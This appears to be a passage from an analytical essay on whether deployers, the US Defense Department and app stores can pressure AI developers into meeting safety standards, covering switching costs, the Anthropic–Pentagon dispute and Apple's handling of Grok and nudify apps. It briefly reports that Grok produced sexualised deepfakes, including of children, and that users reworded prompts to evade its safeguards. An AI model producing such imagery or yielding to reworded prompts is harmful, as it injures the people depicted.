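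He also cites research on OpenRouter data from May to September 2025. Closed models, which customers can use only through their developers or licensed partners, handled about 80 per cent of tokens, although open-weight models performed about 90 per cent as well. Taboga writes that the closed models cost around six times as much, but the two average prices he quotes, $1.86 and $0.23 per million tokens, give a ratio of about eight. Either way, customers paid a large premium for reliability, somewhat better performance and the convenience of not switching.

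His newer figures look quite different:

| Week beginning | Total tokens on OpenRouter | Closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

The four developers' share fell sharply in six months, even though their traffic nearly tripled. Many customers may have kept their existing work where it was and sent new work elsewhere. That would still matter to a developer, because forgone profit counts as much as lost profit in the compliance condition. But it would be a slower and less visible punishment than mass cancellations.

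Some companies do leave a provider entirely. Lindy, a startup, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. So a large enough reward can outweigh the costs of switching, but a safety standard rarely saves a deployer that much.

If enough deployers left together to hurt a leading developer, its rivals might not have the computing capacity to take on all their work. Moonshot, for example, stopped taking new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity.

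### Using several developers at once

Many large companies already spread their work across developers. In a January 2026 survey of 100 executives at the world's 2,000 largest companies, 81 per cent said their firms used three or more families of models, up from 68 per cent in mid-2025. Costa, who reports the survey, notes that Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm behind it, holds a stake in OpenAI. The 81 per cent figure includes models that a company was only testing.

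Some of these companies are trying not to depend on a single AI developer. JPMorgan built an internal AI portal for more than 200,000 employees that can switch between outside models, and its head of data said the plan was "not to be beholden to any one model provider". Goldman Sachs built its assistant to work with models from four developers. The US Department of Defense, whose use of Claude became a test of a buyer's power, also has contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI. Morgan Stanley instead chose to rely on OpenAI.

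Routing software sends each request to whichever model suits it, and lets a deployer move some of its traffic between models by changing a setting. Costa cites FrugalGPT, a research system that tries cheaper models first and uses expensive ones only when necessary. It matched the best model's quality at up to 98 per cent lower cost. Even with a router, the deployer still has to complete security reviews and contracts for each developer.

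The market has also become less concentrated. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that between early 2023 and early 2026 OpenAI's market share fell from 65 to 34 per cent and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index fell from 4,558 to 2,086. The index is the sum of the squares of companies' percentage shares, so a market split equally between two companies would score 5,000 and one split equally among five would score 2,000. Du calls the current market moderately concentrated, using an older US threshold of 2,500 for high concentration, but the 2023 US merger guidelines class any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

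Langfuse (2025), which makes monitoring software for AI applications, reports a similar decline in its own data, with OpenAI's share falling from 82.7 to 55.3 per cent in the year to September 2025. These figures measure different things, and none of them measures how many customers left. In a market growing this fast, shares can change a lot even if few customers leave their provider.

A company with three suppliers may not be able to drop one easily. Costa argues that companies buy from several developers because the models are good at different tasks and so complement each other. If Harvey drafts with Gemini and analyses cases with o3, losing either would make its product worse.

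Splitting purchases also weakens the threat by giving each developer less to lose. Suppose the buyers in the invented example divide their business equally between two developers, so each earns $10 million from them instead of $20 million. Compliance still costs each developer $8 million, so the buyers' chance of leaving has to reach 80 per cent before either complies, twice the earlier figure. Having a second supplier ready does make leaving more likely, but a company would have more influence if it gave most of its work to one developer and kept a tested replacement in reserve than if it divided its work evenly. It would, however, be paying for a replacement it rarely uses.

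### When the developer ends the relationship

Developers regularly force customers to switch models. OpenAI gave customers six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), most software only needs the model's name changed in the code, but versions that customers had fine-tuned stop working on the same day. Google planned to redirect requests for two of its older models automatically, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), so the answers could change without any action by the customer.

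A forced upgrade is probably a good time for a deployer to threaten to leave. The deployer has to test its prompts on a new model anyway, so trying a rival's model at the same time adds less work than it would mid-contract. The upgrade also gives the deployer a reason to ask whether the new model meets the standard the old one met.

A developer can also cut off a particular customer. AI Central's *Access Revoked* recounts two cases from 2025. In June, Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, a coding tool. Two months later, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access after finding that OpenAI employees had used Claude for internal comparisons before a major launch.

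The largest case so far involved Cursor, another coding tool. SpaceX, which also owns the developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new ones in the meantime. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says OpenAI was ending supply because it lacked confidence that SpaceX would keep to the terms of service. It cites earlier breaches by Elon Musk's companies and the need to control how customers use Astra, OpenAI's most capable model. The contract let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership.

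Here the developer was trying to make a deployer follow its rules, using the kind of threat that deployers would need to make against developers. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models served about 5 per cent of Cursor's traffic. Users could also have connected their own OpenAI accounts, or reached the models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. Cursor had other suppliers, and Anthropic promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor on the day of the announcement. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Cursor already offered Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI division. Truell nevertheless complained that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure".

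OpenAI never carried out the threat. It extended Cursor's access on 12 November and reached a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December, by which time SpaceX had renamed the product Grok Build. According to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), the agreement keeps OpenAI's models available, adds Astra, and strengthens protections on the use of the models and their outputs.

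The companies have not published the details, so it is hard to tell who gave way. OpenAI may have won the safeguards it wanted. It may also have needed the business. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays speculation that OpenAI wanted more revenue before listing on the stock market. A developer's threat to leave, like a deployer's, is hard to carry out because leaving costs money.

### Suppliers that compete with their customers

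A developer that sells its own coding tool competes with customers like Cursor, and it can hurt them without ending a contract. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a provider that sells access to its AI model and also competes with the buyers by selling a finished product. The provider sets an access fee and chooses the quality of service each product receives, such as its speed or the length of text it can handle. Giving rivals poor service wins customers for the provider's own product, but it also drives some rivals away, and the provider loses their fees.

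In Besanson's simplest case, where all the rivals are alike, the provider gives its own product better service when

α·g·S·(1 − S + s) > f·ρ·η/q.

The left side is what the provider's own product gains. It depends on α (the share of a product's quality that comes from the AI service), the product's profit margin g, and the market shares of that product (S) and of each rival (s). The right side is the income at risk, where f is the access fee, ρ is the probability that a rival buys access, and q is the quality of service it gets. η measures how strongly rivals respond to worse service by closing down, moving to another provider or redirecting some of their traffic.

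With invented values of 0.6 for α, 1.67 for g, 0.4 for S and 0.1 for s, the left side is 0.28. If fρ/q is 0.5, rivals find it hard to leave and η is 0.4, the right side is 0.20, so the provider favours its own product. If η is 0.8 instead, the right side is 0.40 and the provider no longer gains by doing so.

A deployer that depends on one developer may hesitate to demand a safety standard at all, because the developer could respond with slower service or later access to new models. Being able to leave therefore protects a deployer's everyday service and also strengthens its demands.

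Besanson models only one provider and expects the effect to be weaker where routing software makes switching easy. He thinks restricted access to the most capable models is a more durable source of power. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 generally but limited the more capable Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. A rival can offer a cheaper version of an ordinary model, but a deployer without access to the best one may have no substitute. A developer can have good safety reasons for restricting access and still gain power over every customer that wants it.

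## Can one very large buyer impose its terms?

In 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic accept a contract term it had refused. Unlike most deployers, the department had a huge budget, several other developers ready to sell to it, and the legal powers of a government. If any single customer can dictate terms to a developer, it should be this one. But the department wanted fewer limits on how it could use Anthropic's model, so its pressure worked against the developer's safety rules.

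### A contract with two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that the defence department granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department's work already allowed more than its commercial policy, including offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human making the decision.

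In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every department contract for AI services.

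The two limits were promises in a contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the department used the model.

### Who decides what a lawful use is worth

The department's argument begins with the democratic principle that elected leaders and their appointees decide how the military fights, within laws that Congress passes, and nobody elected Anthropic. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) quotes a statement in which the department refused to let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses of a critical capability.

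The department also worried, on practical grounds, that a commander who planned an operation around an AI system might not be able to count on it. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. In a memorandum of 2 March, he warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although the chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection.

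The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the department, offers a more moderate version of this argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a company supplying a mission-critical system while keeping control over lawful military uses of it.

Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly technical. It believed Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake would cause. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, so a use could be lawful and still be an abuse. Claude might also collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei said the limits covered broad areas of use and gave Anthropic no say in operational decisions. He repeatedly offered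 to help the department move to another supplier.

The department and Anthropic disagree mainly over the word "lawful". The department thinks the law already sets the right limit, while Anthropic thinks the law has fallen behind the technology. Anthropic has a stronger case on weapons, because a manufacturer usually knows better than its customer where a product fails. Its objection to surveillance is at least partly political, and a company has a weaker claim to decide for a country that its laws are out of date.

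### From a deadline to a blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. His threats treated Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as an essential supplier.

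Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the US military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language, writing that "we are very close here". The next day the Defense Department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

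The department had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic went to two courts on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and one of the two designations. Fortune's *U.S. judge blocks Pentagon's 'Orwellian notion'* (2026) reports that she did not require the department to use Claude or prevent it from switching to other providers. She wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude".

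The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, however, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military procurement during a war.

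Each court's final ruling favoured the same side as its preliminary one. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation it was reviewing.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse. Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks this one probably will, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. By early December there were no reports of a decision. The department could therefore keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work its contractors did for it, while Lin's injunction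 still blocked the wider bans.

### Why the two courts disagreed

Part of the answer is in the wording of the statutes:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
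| Why the department acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of notice beforehand | Violated due process | Harmless |
| Designation | Struck down | Upheld |

Congress passed the first statute after concerns in 2010 that global supply chains left military systems open to attack. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit that statute's definition of a risk. The second statute is part of a supply-chain security law from 2018. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that Anthropic read "otherwise manipulate" as requiring malice, because the words before it describe malicious acts. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, reading the statute to cover a supplier with no hostile intent if the supplier's choices stop a system from doing what the government needs.

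The courts also drew different conclusions from the same technical facts. By the summer the government had stopped claiming that Anthropic could access a model already running on military systems. Lin thought this removed the main justification for the designation, since a deployed model does not change and the department and its cloud providers test each new one before approving it. The D.C. Circuit thought Anthropic's role in training the model was enough to justify the designation. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the majority's finding that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin's order discusses one such case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem.

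Lin and the D.C. Circuit majority disagreed over free speech, and the statutes do not explain that disagreement. Lin relied on the department's own words. Michael's memorandum said that the risk had grown when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and Hegseth had publicly accused the company of arrogance. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the failed negotiations, not Anthropic's criticism, had caused the designation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

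The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer worries about how far the majority's reasoning could extend, and asks whether a cloud provider would become a supply-chain risk by saying it will cut off service if the government does not pay its bills. A legal analysis on Mondaq warns AI developers more directly that, under the ruling, ordinary model training, safety guardrails and contractual limits on use can all count as "manipulation".

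If a private safety standard required models to refuse certain surveillance tasks, a developer that complied could lose military customers. Those lost sales would be part of the cost of compliance.

### How the order reached contractors

The department's own contract with Anthropic was worth at most $100 million a year on average. Hegseth's ban threatened far more of Anthropic's business because it also applied to the department's suppliers. Taken literally, it meant that a company that sold boots to the army and used Claude for payroll would have had to stop doing one or the other.

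Anthropic told the court that the full restrictions would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers told the company they had doubts about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons. In terms of the compliance condition, the ban let the department affect Anthropic's profit from many other customers.

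Contractors responded differently. O'Brien and Toropin report that the arms maker Lockheed Martin promised to follow the government's direction and look for other models. It expected little disruption because it did not depend on any single developer. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence.

Lin called Hegseth's ban a secondary boycott and found that the statute did not authorize it. The designation that survived is narrower. According to Mondaq, it applies only once a contracting officer has included it in a particular contract or solicitation, and only to what the contractor supplies or uses to perform that contract. A contractor can keep using Claude for back-office work, but it has to make a "reasonable inquiry" into where it uses Claude and be ready to document that this use is separate from the contract work,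 so some companies may find it simpler to drop Claude altogether.

Private buyers could copy this narrower rule. A bank could require its software suppliers to do their work for the bank using only models that meet a safety standard, without restricting which models they use for other customers.

### Seven months to remove Claude

Hegseth's deadline for removing Claude was the end of August. In June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the department expected to finish moving its classified work within weeks. In early October a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).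 The removal took just over seven months, about a month longer than planned.

The most detailed account of the delay is a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*. Former officials and contractors told the BBC that the department was still using Claude the week before its announcement, for research, intelligence work and operations against Iran. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, the department's main platform for organising intelligence, which the software company Palantir runs. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, which carries more of the BBC report, adds that analysts used Maven to pass satellite images and drone footage to Claude and other language models, partly to identify possible targets.

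Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the slow removal showed such systems are not "plug and play". Her explanation is plausible, but the BBC found no official reason for the missed deadline. The war with Iran began the day after the order, and replacing a working intelligence tool during a war is risky even if the software is easy to change. Lin's injunction probably explains little of the delay, because it left the department free to switch.

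The department's threat remained credible despite the delay, because Anthropic could expect to keep some of the business for only a few extra months. A smaller customer, with fewer engineers and no alternative suppliers already under contract, would find the same threat harder to carry out.

The government also did not want to give up one Anthropic product, Mythos, a new model with an unusual ability to find security flaws in software. In April, after the blacklisting, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on the model. News reports cited in Lin's order said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment".

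### What the pressure achieved

Anthropic made its largest concessions in ordinary negotiations, when it gave up most of its usage restrictions. The public threats that followed won no further concessions. On 20 November, in an interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael still complained that Anthropic would not do what the department needed. He said its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which are much broader restrictions than the two limits described in Lin's order.

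The compliance condition assumes that a developer cares only about profit, and Anthropic's refusal does not easily fit that assumption. The company told the court that removing the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Refusal also brought commercial benefits. In the first week of March, more than a million people signed up for Claude every day, by Anthropic's count, and it became the top AI app in Apple's store in more than 20 countries. A developer that resists a buyer may gain other customers who admire its refusal.

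Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, but no court has confirmed that estimate. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November, more than any company before it. The listing does not prove the blacklist was harmless, since Lin had blocked its broadest parts in March. She made the same point about the company's revenue growth in the spring.

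The department got its unrestricted models from other developers. Hours after the order of 27 February, OpenAI announced a deal to replace Claude in classified systems, and Google and xAI also signed contracts. Under Hegseth's January memorandum, all of these contracts should contain the clause on lawful use. OpenAI said it had sought protections similar to Anthropic's, but it later had to amend its agreements, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". So a developer may be able to accept the clause and still negotiate some limits, but how much these restrict the department depends on contract wording that outsiders cannot easily judge. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal note, for which he later apologised.

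Anthropic's rivals may have been willing to accept the government's terms from the start. Hegseth said three days before the order that the other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Their acceptance therefore doesn't show that the punishment of Anthropic frightened them, though Lin thought the government meant to make a public example of the company to deter others.

### Civilian agencies and stricter demands

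Trump's order reached agencies with no part in the dispute. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, suspended Claude on USAi, its AI service for other agencies. The Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs also cut off access within days. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude. In the messages quoted in Lin's order, officials tell staff to stop using the product but don't ask Anthropic for new terms. The ban on Anthropic spread to civilian agencies, but the clause in Hegseth's January memorandum applied only to Defense Department contracts.

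Governments can also use procurement to demand more of developers, as the same court record shows. Before Anthropic could sell Claude for sensitive work, it had to go through 18 months of vetting for its security clearance and get authorisation under FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks the security of cloud services. The department and outside cloud providers also evaluate each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. A developer must pass these checks to get the business, whether or not it agrees with the requirements.

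These rules come close to a binding standard, but they protect the buyer's own data and operations. They do not require a developer to make its models safer for other customers, or to take more care with systems it uses internally. The dispute is not an example of a public buyer asking a frontier developer to do either.

### Power to loosen, power to replace

A large buyer may find it easier to loosen a developer's limits than to tighten them. Deleting a restriction from a contract takes little engineering or testing, while meeting a stricter standard can mean months of extra work and a delayed release. The same threat of lost sales could therefore persuade a developer to drop a safety rule but not to add one. This is only a tendency, because some developers put a high value on keeping a rule, as Anthropic's refusal shows.

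The department would probably deny that it was lowering safety, because the law still applied to everything it did and a model that refuses an instruction in combat could get soldiers killed. That is a fair point, but it also shows that a buyer cares most about risks to itself. The department is harmed when a model refuses a military task, while much of the harm would fall on other people if it used AI for mass surveillance.

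Replacing a supplier also achieves less for safety than it did for the department, which only needed models without the two limits and could get them elsewhere. If a hospital chain drops a developer for testing its models poorly, the chain's own patients are safer, but the developer can keep testing poorly and selling to everyone else. The chain changes the developer's conduct only if the lost sales cost more than better testing would.

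Anthropic may be unusually hard to pressure. A developer less attached to its limits would probably have given in sooner, and Anthropic's rivals appear to have accepted the department's clause with little resistance. On the other hand, the department used threats that no private buyer can make. A hospital chain cannot declare a developer a danger to national security or order thousands of other companies to stop dealing with it.

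## Can app stores and cloud catalogues enforce a standard on the models they carry?

The Defense Department needed unusual legal powers to threaten Anthropic's sales to other customers. An app store or cloud catalogue can affect thousands of customers at once without such powers, because those customers already get the product through it. These platforms also set rules for the products they carry and can remove any that break the rules. Apple came close to removing Grok in January 2026.

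### How Apple dealt with Grok

Early that month, people were using Grok to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images. Grok was available inside the social network X and as a separate app, both run by Elon Musk's companies. A coalition including EPIC, a US privacy group, estimated in a letter that Grok produced 3 million sexual deepfakes in 11 days, about 23,000 of them depicting children.

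Three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps. According to U.S. Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, they told the two chief executives that ignoring X's behaviour would "make a mockery" of the companies' moderation. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* reports that Apple has long defended its control over iPhone apps by saying that its review keeps users safer, and that the senators argued leaving Grok alone would weaken that defence in court.

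Apple did not comment publicly at the time. It later described its actions in a letter to the senators, which NBC News obtained. MacRumors and MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026) report this sequence:

1. Apple found both X and Grok in breach of its guidelines and demanded a plan for moderating content.
2. It rejected a first fix because the changes "didn't go far enough".
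3. It looked at the next versions and decided that X had "substantially resolved" its violations but Grok had not. It rejected the Grok update and warned that it could remove the app.
4. After more discussion and more changes, it approved a later version of Grok.

Apple therefore checked an unwilling developer's product, threatened a real penalty and got changes. Few of the customers in the earlier sections managed as much. But governments and regulators were also applying pressure. The British media regulator, the European Commission and California's attorney general had all opened investigations, and Indonesia had blocked Grok. X had also announced its own limits. Apple's threat probably helped, but nobody can say how much of the change it caused.

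After the changes, NBC News found far fewer sexualised deepfakes on X, but Grok could still make similar images, and some users had reworded their prompts to get around the safeguards. X replied that it strictly prohibits such images and that xAI monitors use, studies evasion attempts and updates its models often. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026), by a campaigner against deepfake abuse, notes that both stores still carried Grok in early December. By then the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon had sued SpaceX, xAI's owner, over sexualised images made with Grok.

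Apple also made its threat in private, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*, so the threat could not show other developers what Apple would tolerate. A public warning would have put pressure on them too, without taking more of reviewers' time.

### The same rule across the whole store

Grok was one of many apps that could undress people in photographs. For *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group, searched both stores in January for terms such as "nudify" and "undress", and also tried apps from a list that CNBC had shared. Using only free features, the researchers uploaded AI-generated pictures of clothed women and asked each app to remove the clothes or put the face on a naked body. They found 47 apps that did this in Apple's store and 55 in Google's. Since 38 were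 in both, there were 64 different apps.

Google's and Apple's app stores already had rules against apps that claim to undress people. Google bans them specifically. Apple's rule covered content that is "offensive, insensitive, upsetting", or "just plain creepy". This wording gives reviewers a lot of discretion, but developers can learn little from it about what they must prevent.

The group published two more investigations that year:

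| Published in 2026 | Apps found | Downloads | Revenue of the apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 47 Apple, 55 Google | 705 million | $117 million |
| April | 18 Apple, 20 Google | 483 million | $122 million |
| October | 135 across both stores | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion |

The April figures come from Android Authority (2026). The table doesn't show a trend, because the Tech Transparency Project searched differently each time. For its October report, *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), the group set up four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, two in each store, and used parental controls on one account in each store. It entered 14 search terms and tested the first 15 apps for each. Some terms were as general as "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator".

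Those general terms probably explain much of the jump in revenue. If a popular photo editor could also show a stranger in lingerie, all of its revenue would count, including money from people who only wanted to brighten their photos. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) notes that the 135 include apps that could add a bikini or lingerie, and that the group did not say how many could produce full nudity. Apple objected to the "nudify" label for some of the editing apps.

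The $3.9 billion is what the analytics firm AppMagic estimates the apps themselves made worldwide, although Sherman presents it as what Apple and Google earned. The stores take up to 30 per cent of purchases inside an app. If the figure measures what users paid, the stores' share was at most about $1.2 billion across all uses of those apps. The same calculation gives at most $35 million for the January list.

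Even with these corrections, the stores were enforcing their rules poorly. Without parental controls, the imaginary boy could get 61 of the apps from Apple and 47 from Google. With controls, he could get 24 from Apple and 51 from Google. Both stores base age ratings on what developers say about their own apps. Apple's store rated one app, DreamFace, suitable for nine-year-olds, but in the January test it produced a video of a woman dancing topless.

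### Who finds the breaches

Outsiders prompted most of the publicly known enforcement. In January Apple and Google asked the Tech Transparency Project for its list of apps. Apple then told CNBC that it had removed 28 of them and warned other developers, while Google removed 31. In October Apple tightened its guidelines three days after the group asked for comment. The new text bans apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and is stricter about hidden features. Sherman calls this empty talk because Apple's existing policies already prohibited the apps. But the new text gives developers a clearer requirement than "creepy", which matters for checking compliance.

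Developers can act quickly once somebody notices a fault. Bizo Mobile, the Polish company behind an app for trying on clothes, admitted that its product should not undress people. It told the researchers on 23 January that it had released a stronger filter for Android phones that day and that the iPhone version would take longer. Small developers have a strong reason to obey a store that could end most of their business, so the weak point in enforcement is probably detecting violations.

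On 18 November the three senators wrote to Apple, Google and Meta. U.S. Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of 'Nudify' Apps* (2026) quotes their doubts that the stores can "identify repeat offenders" and "monitor apps after approval". The release reports revenue of more than $100 million for apps that their makers advertised on Meta as tools for making sexual images without consent, a narrower group than the 135 apps from October.

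The letter to Meta, also from U.S. Senator Ron Wyden (2026) and his colleagues, describes a more deliberate form of evasion. AI Forensics, a research organisation, had found 444 connected apps and more than 84,000 matching advertisements on Meta's platforms since the start of the year. Some of the apps offered sexual deepfakes only to people who arrived through a Facebook or Instagram advertisement, so a reviewer at Apple who opened one directly would see nothing wrong.

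Apple replied that it strictly prohibits nudify apps and removes developers who add such features after review, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple responds to U.S. senators over ‘nudify’ apps on the App Store* (2026), which relays the reply from the *Guardian*. Apple said it had removed 28 of the apps before it received the October report, and that the researchers had tested older software without its current protections for children. Google said it proactively looks for and removes harmful apps, according to IT之家's *美参议员痛批苹果、谷歌*, a Chinese report on the same exchange. Apple has a fair point about parental controls, but newer controls would not explain why the apps had passed review.

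### What commission does to enforcement

A single small app earns the stores too little for revenue to be a convincing explanation of weak enforcement, though it is the simplest one. DreamFace had earned about $1 million, so the two stores together had made at most $300,000 from it, a negligible sum for Apple. The incentive becomes clearer when we include the chance of getting caught and the cost of a dispute.

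Suppose a store cares only about its own profit. It removes an app that breaks the rules when

q·h > r·R + d.

Here q is the probability that the breach becomes public, h is the damage to the store if it does, r is the store's commission, R is the app's future revenue through the store, and d is the cost of a fight with the developer.

Suppose a small app has $1 million in future revenue and its developer won't fight removal. Removing it would cost the store $300,000. If exposure would do $5 million of damage but the chance of it, q, is only 2 per cent, the expected damage is $100,000, so the store leaves the app up. It also has little reason to pay reviewers to find similar apps. Once a watchdog publishes the app's name, q rises to 1 and the expected damage rises to $5 million, so the store removes the app within hours.

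If a large app would bring in $100 million and a dispute over its removal would cost $20 million, removing it would cost the store $50 million, including $30 million in lost commission. Even when everyone knows about the breach, the store removes the app only if keeping it would do more than $50 million in damage. The store would much rather threaten removal and negotiate a fix, because that reduces the damage and keeps the commission.

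These values are invented, but the pattern fits what happened in January. Dozens of little-known apps stayed in the store until researchers named them, and Apple then quickly removed 28. Grok's developer got several chances to submit a better version. The contrast isn't perfect, because Apple also warned some of the smaller developers before removing anything. Grok also has many legitimate uses, which is a good reason to fix it rather than remove it.

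App stores also earn advertising income from nudify apps. When the researchers searched Apple's store for "nudify" in January, the top result was an advertisement for Collart, an app whose Android version undressed a test figure on request. The first unpaid result was Grok. 404 Media reports that in April, advertisements for nudify apps were the top result in three of the group's searches of Apple's store, where Apple controls all the advertising. The *TTP Report* (2026), from the watchdog's parent organisation, Campaign for Accountability, adds that the stores' autocomplete often suggested new searches for such apps.

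Apple's commission gives it a reason to keep out apps that hurt the buyer, such as fraud or malware, because people buy more apps in a store they trust. That reason is weaker for nudify apps. The person who downloads one usually gets what he wanted, and the victim is the woman in the photograph, who may never have used the store. Deployers likewise notice unreliable models much sooner than they notice harm to strangers.

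Platforms can also have a stake in the models they carry. Apple built ChatGPT into the iPhone, Google sells its own Gemini models, and Amazon has invested in Anthropic. Such a platform may judge a rival's models more strictly than its own or its partner's. A rejected developer will therefore suspect the platform's motives even when the safety reason is genuine.

### Microsoft and Grok 4

The operator of a cloud catalogue can test a model before offering it to customers, as Microsoft did with Grok 4 in 2025. After the model performed poorly in safety tests, Microsoft offered it only to selected customers in a private preview. Microsoft later made it generally available with content filters on by default.

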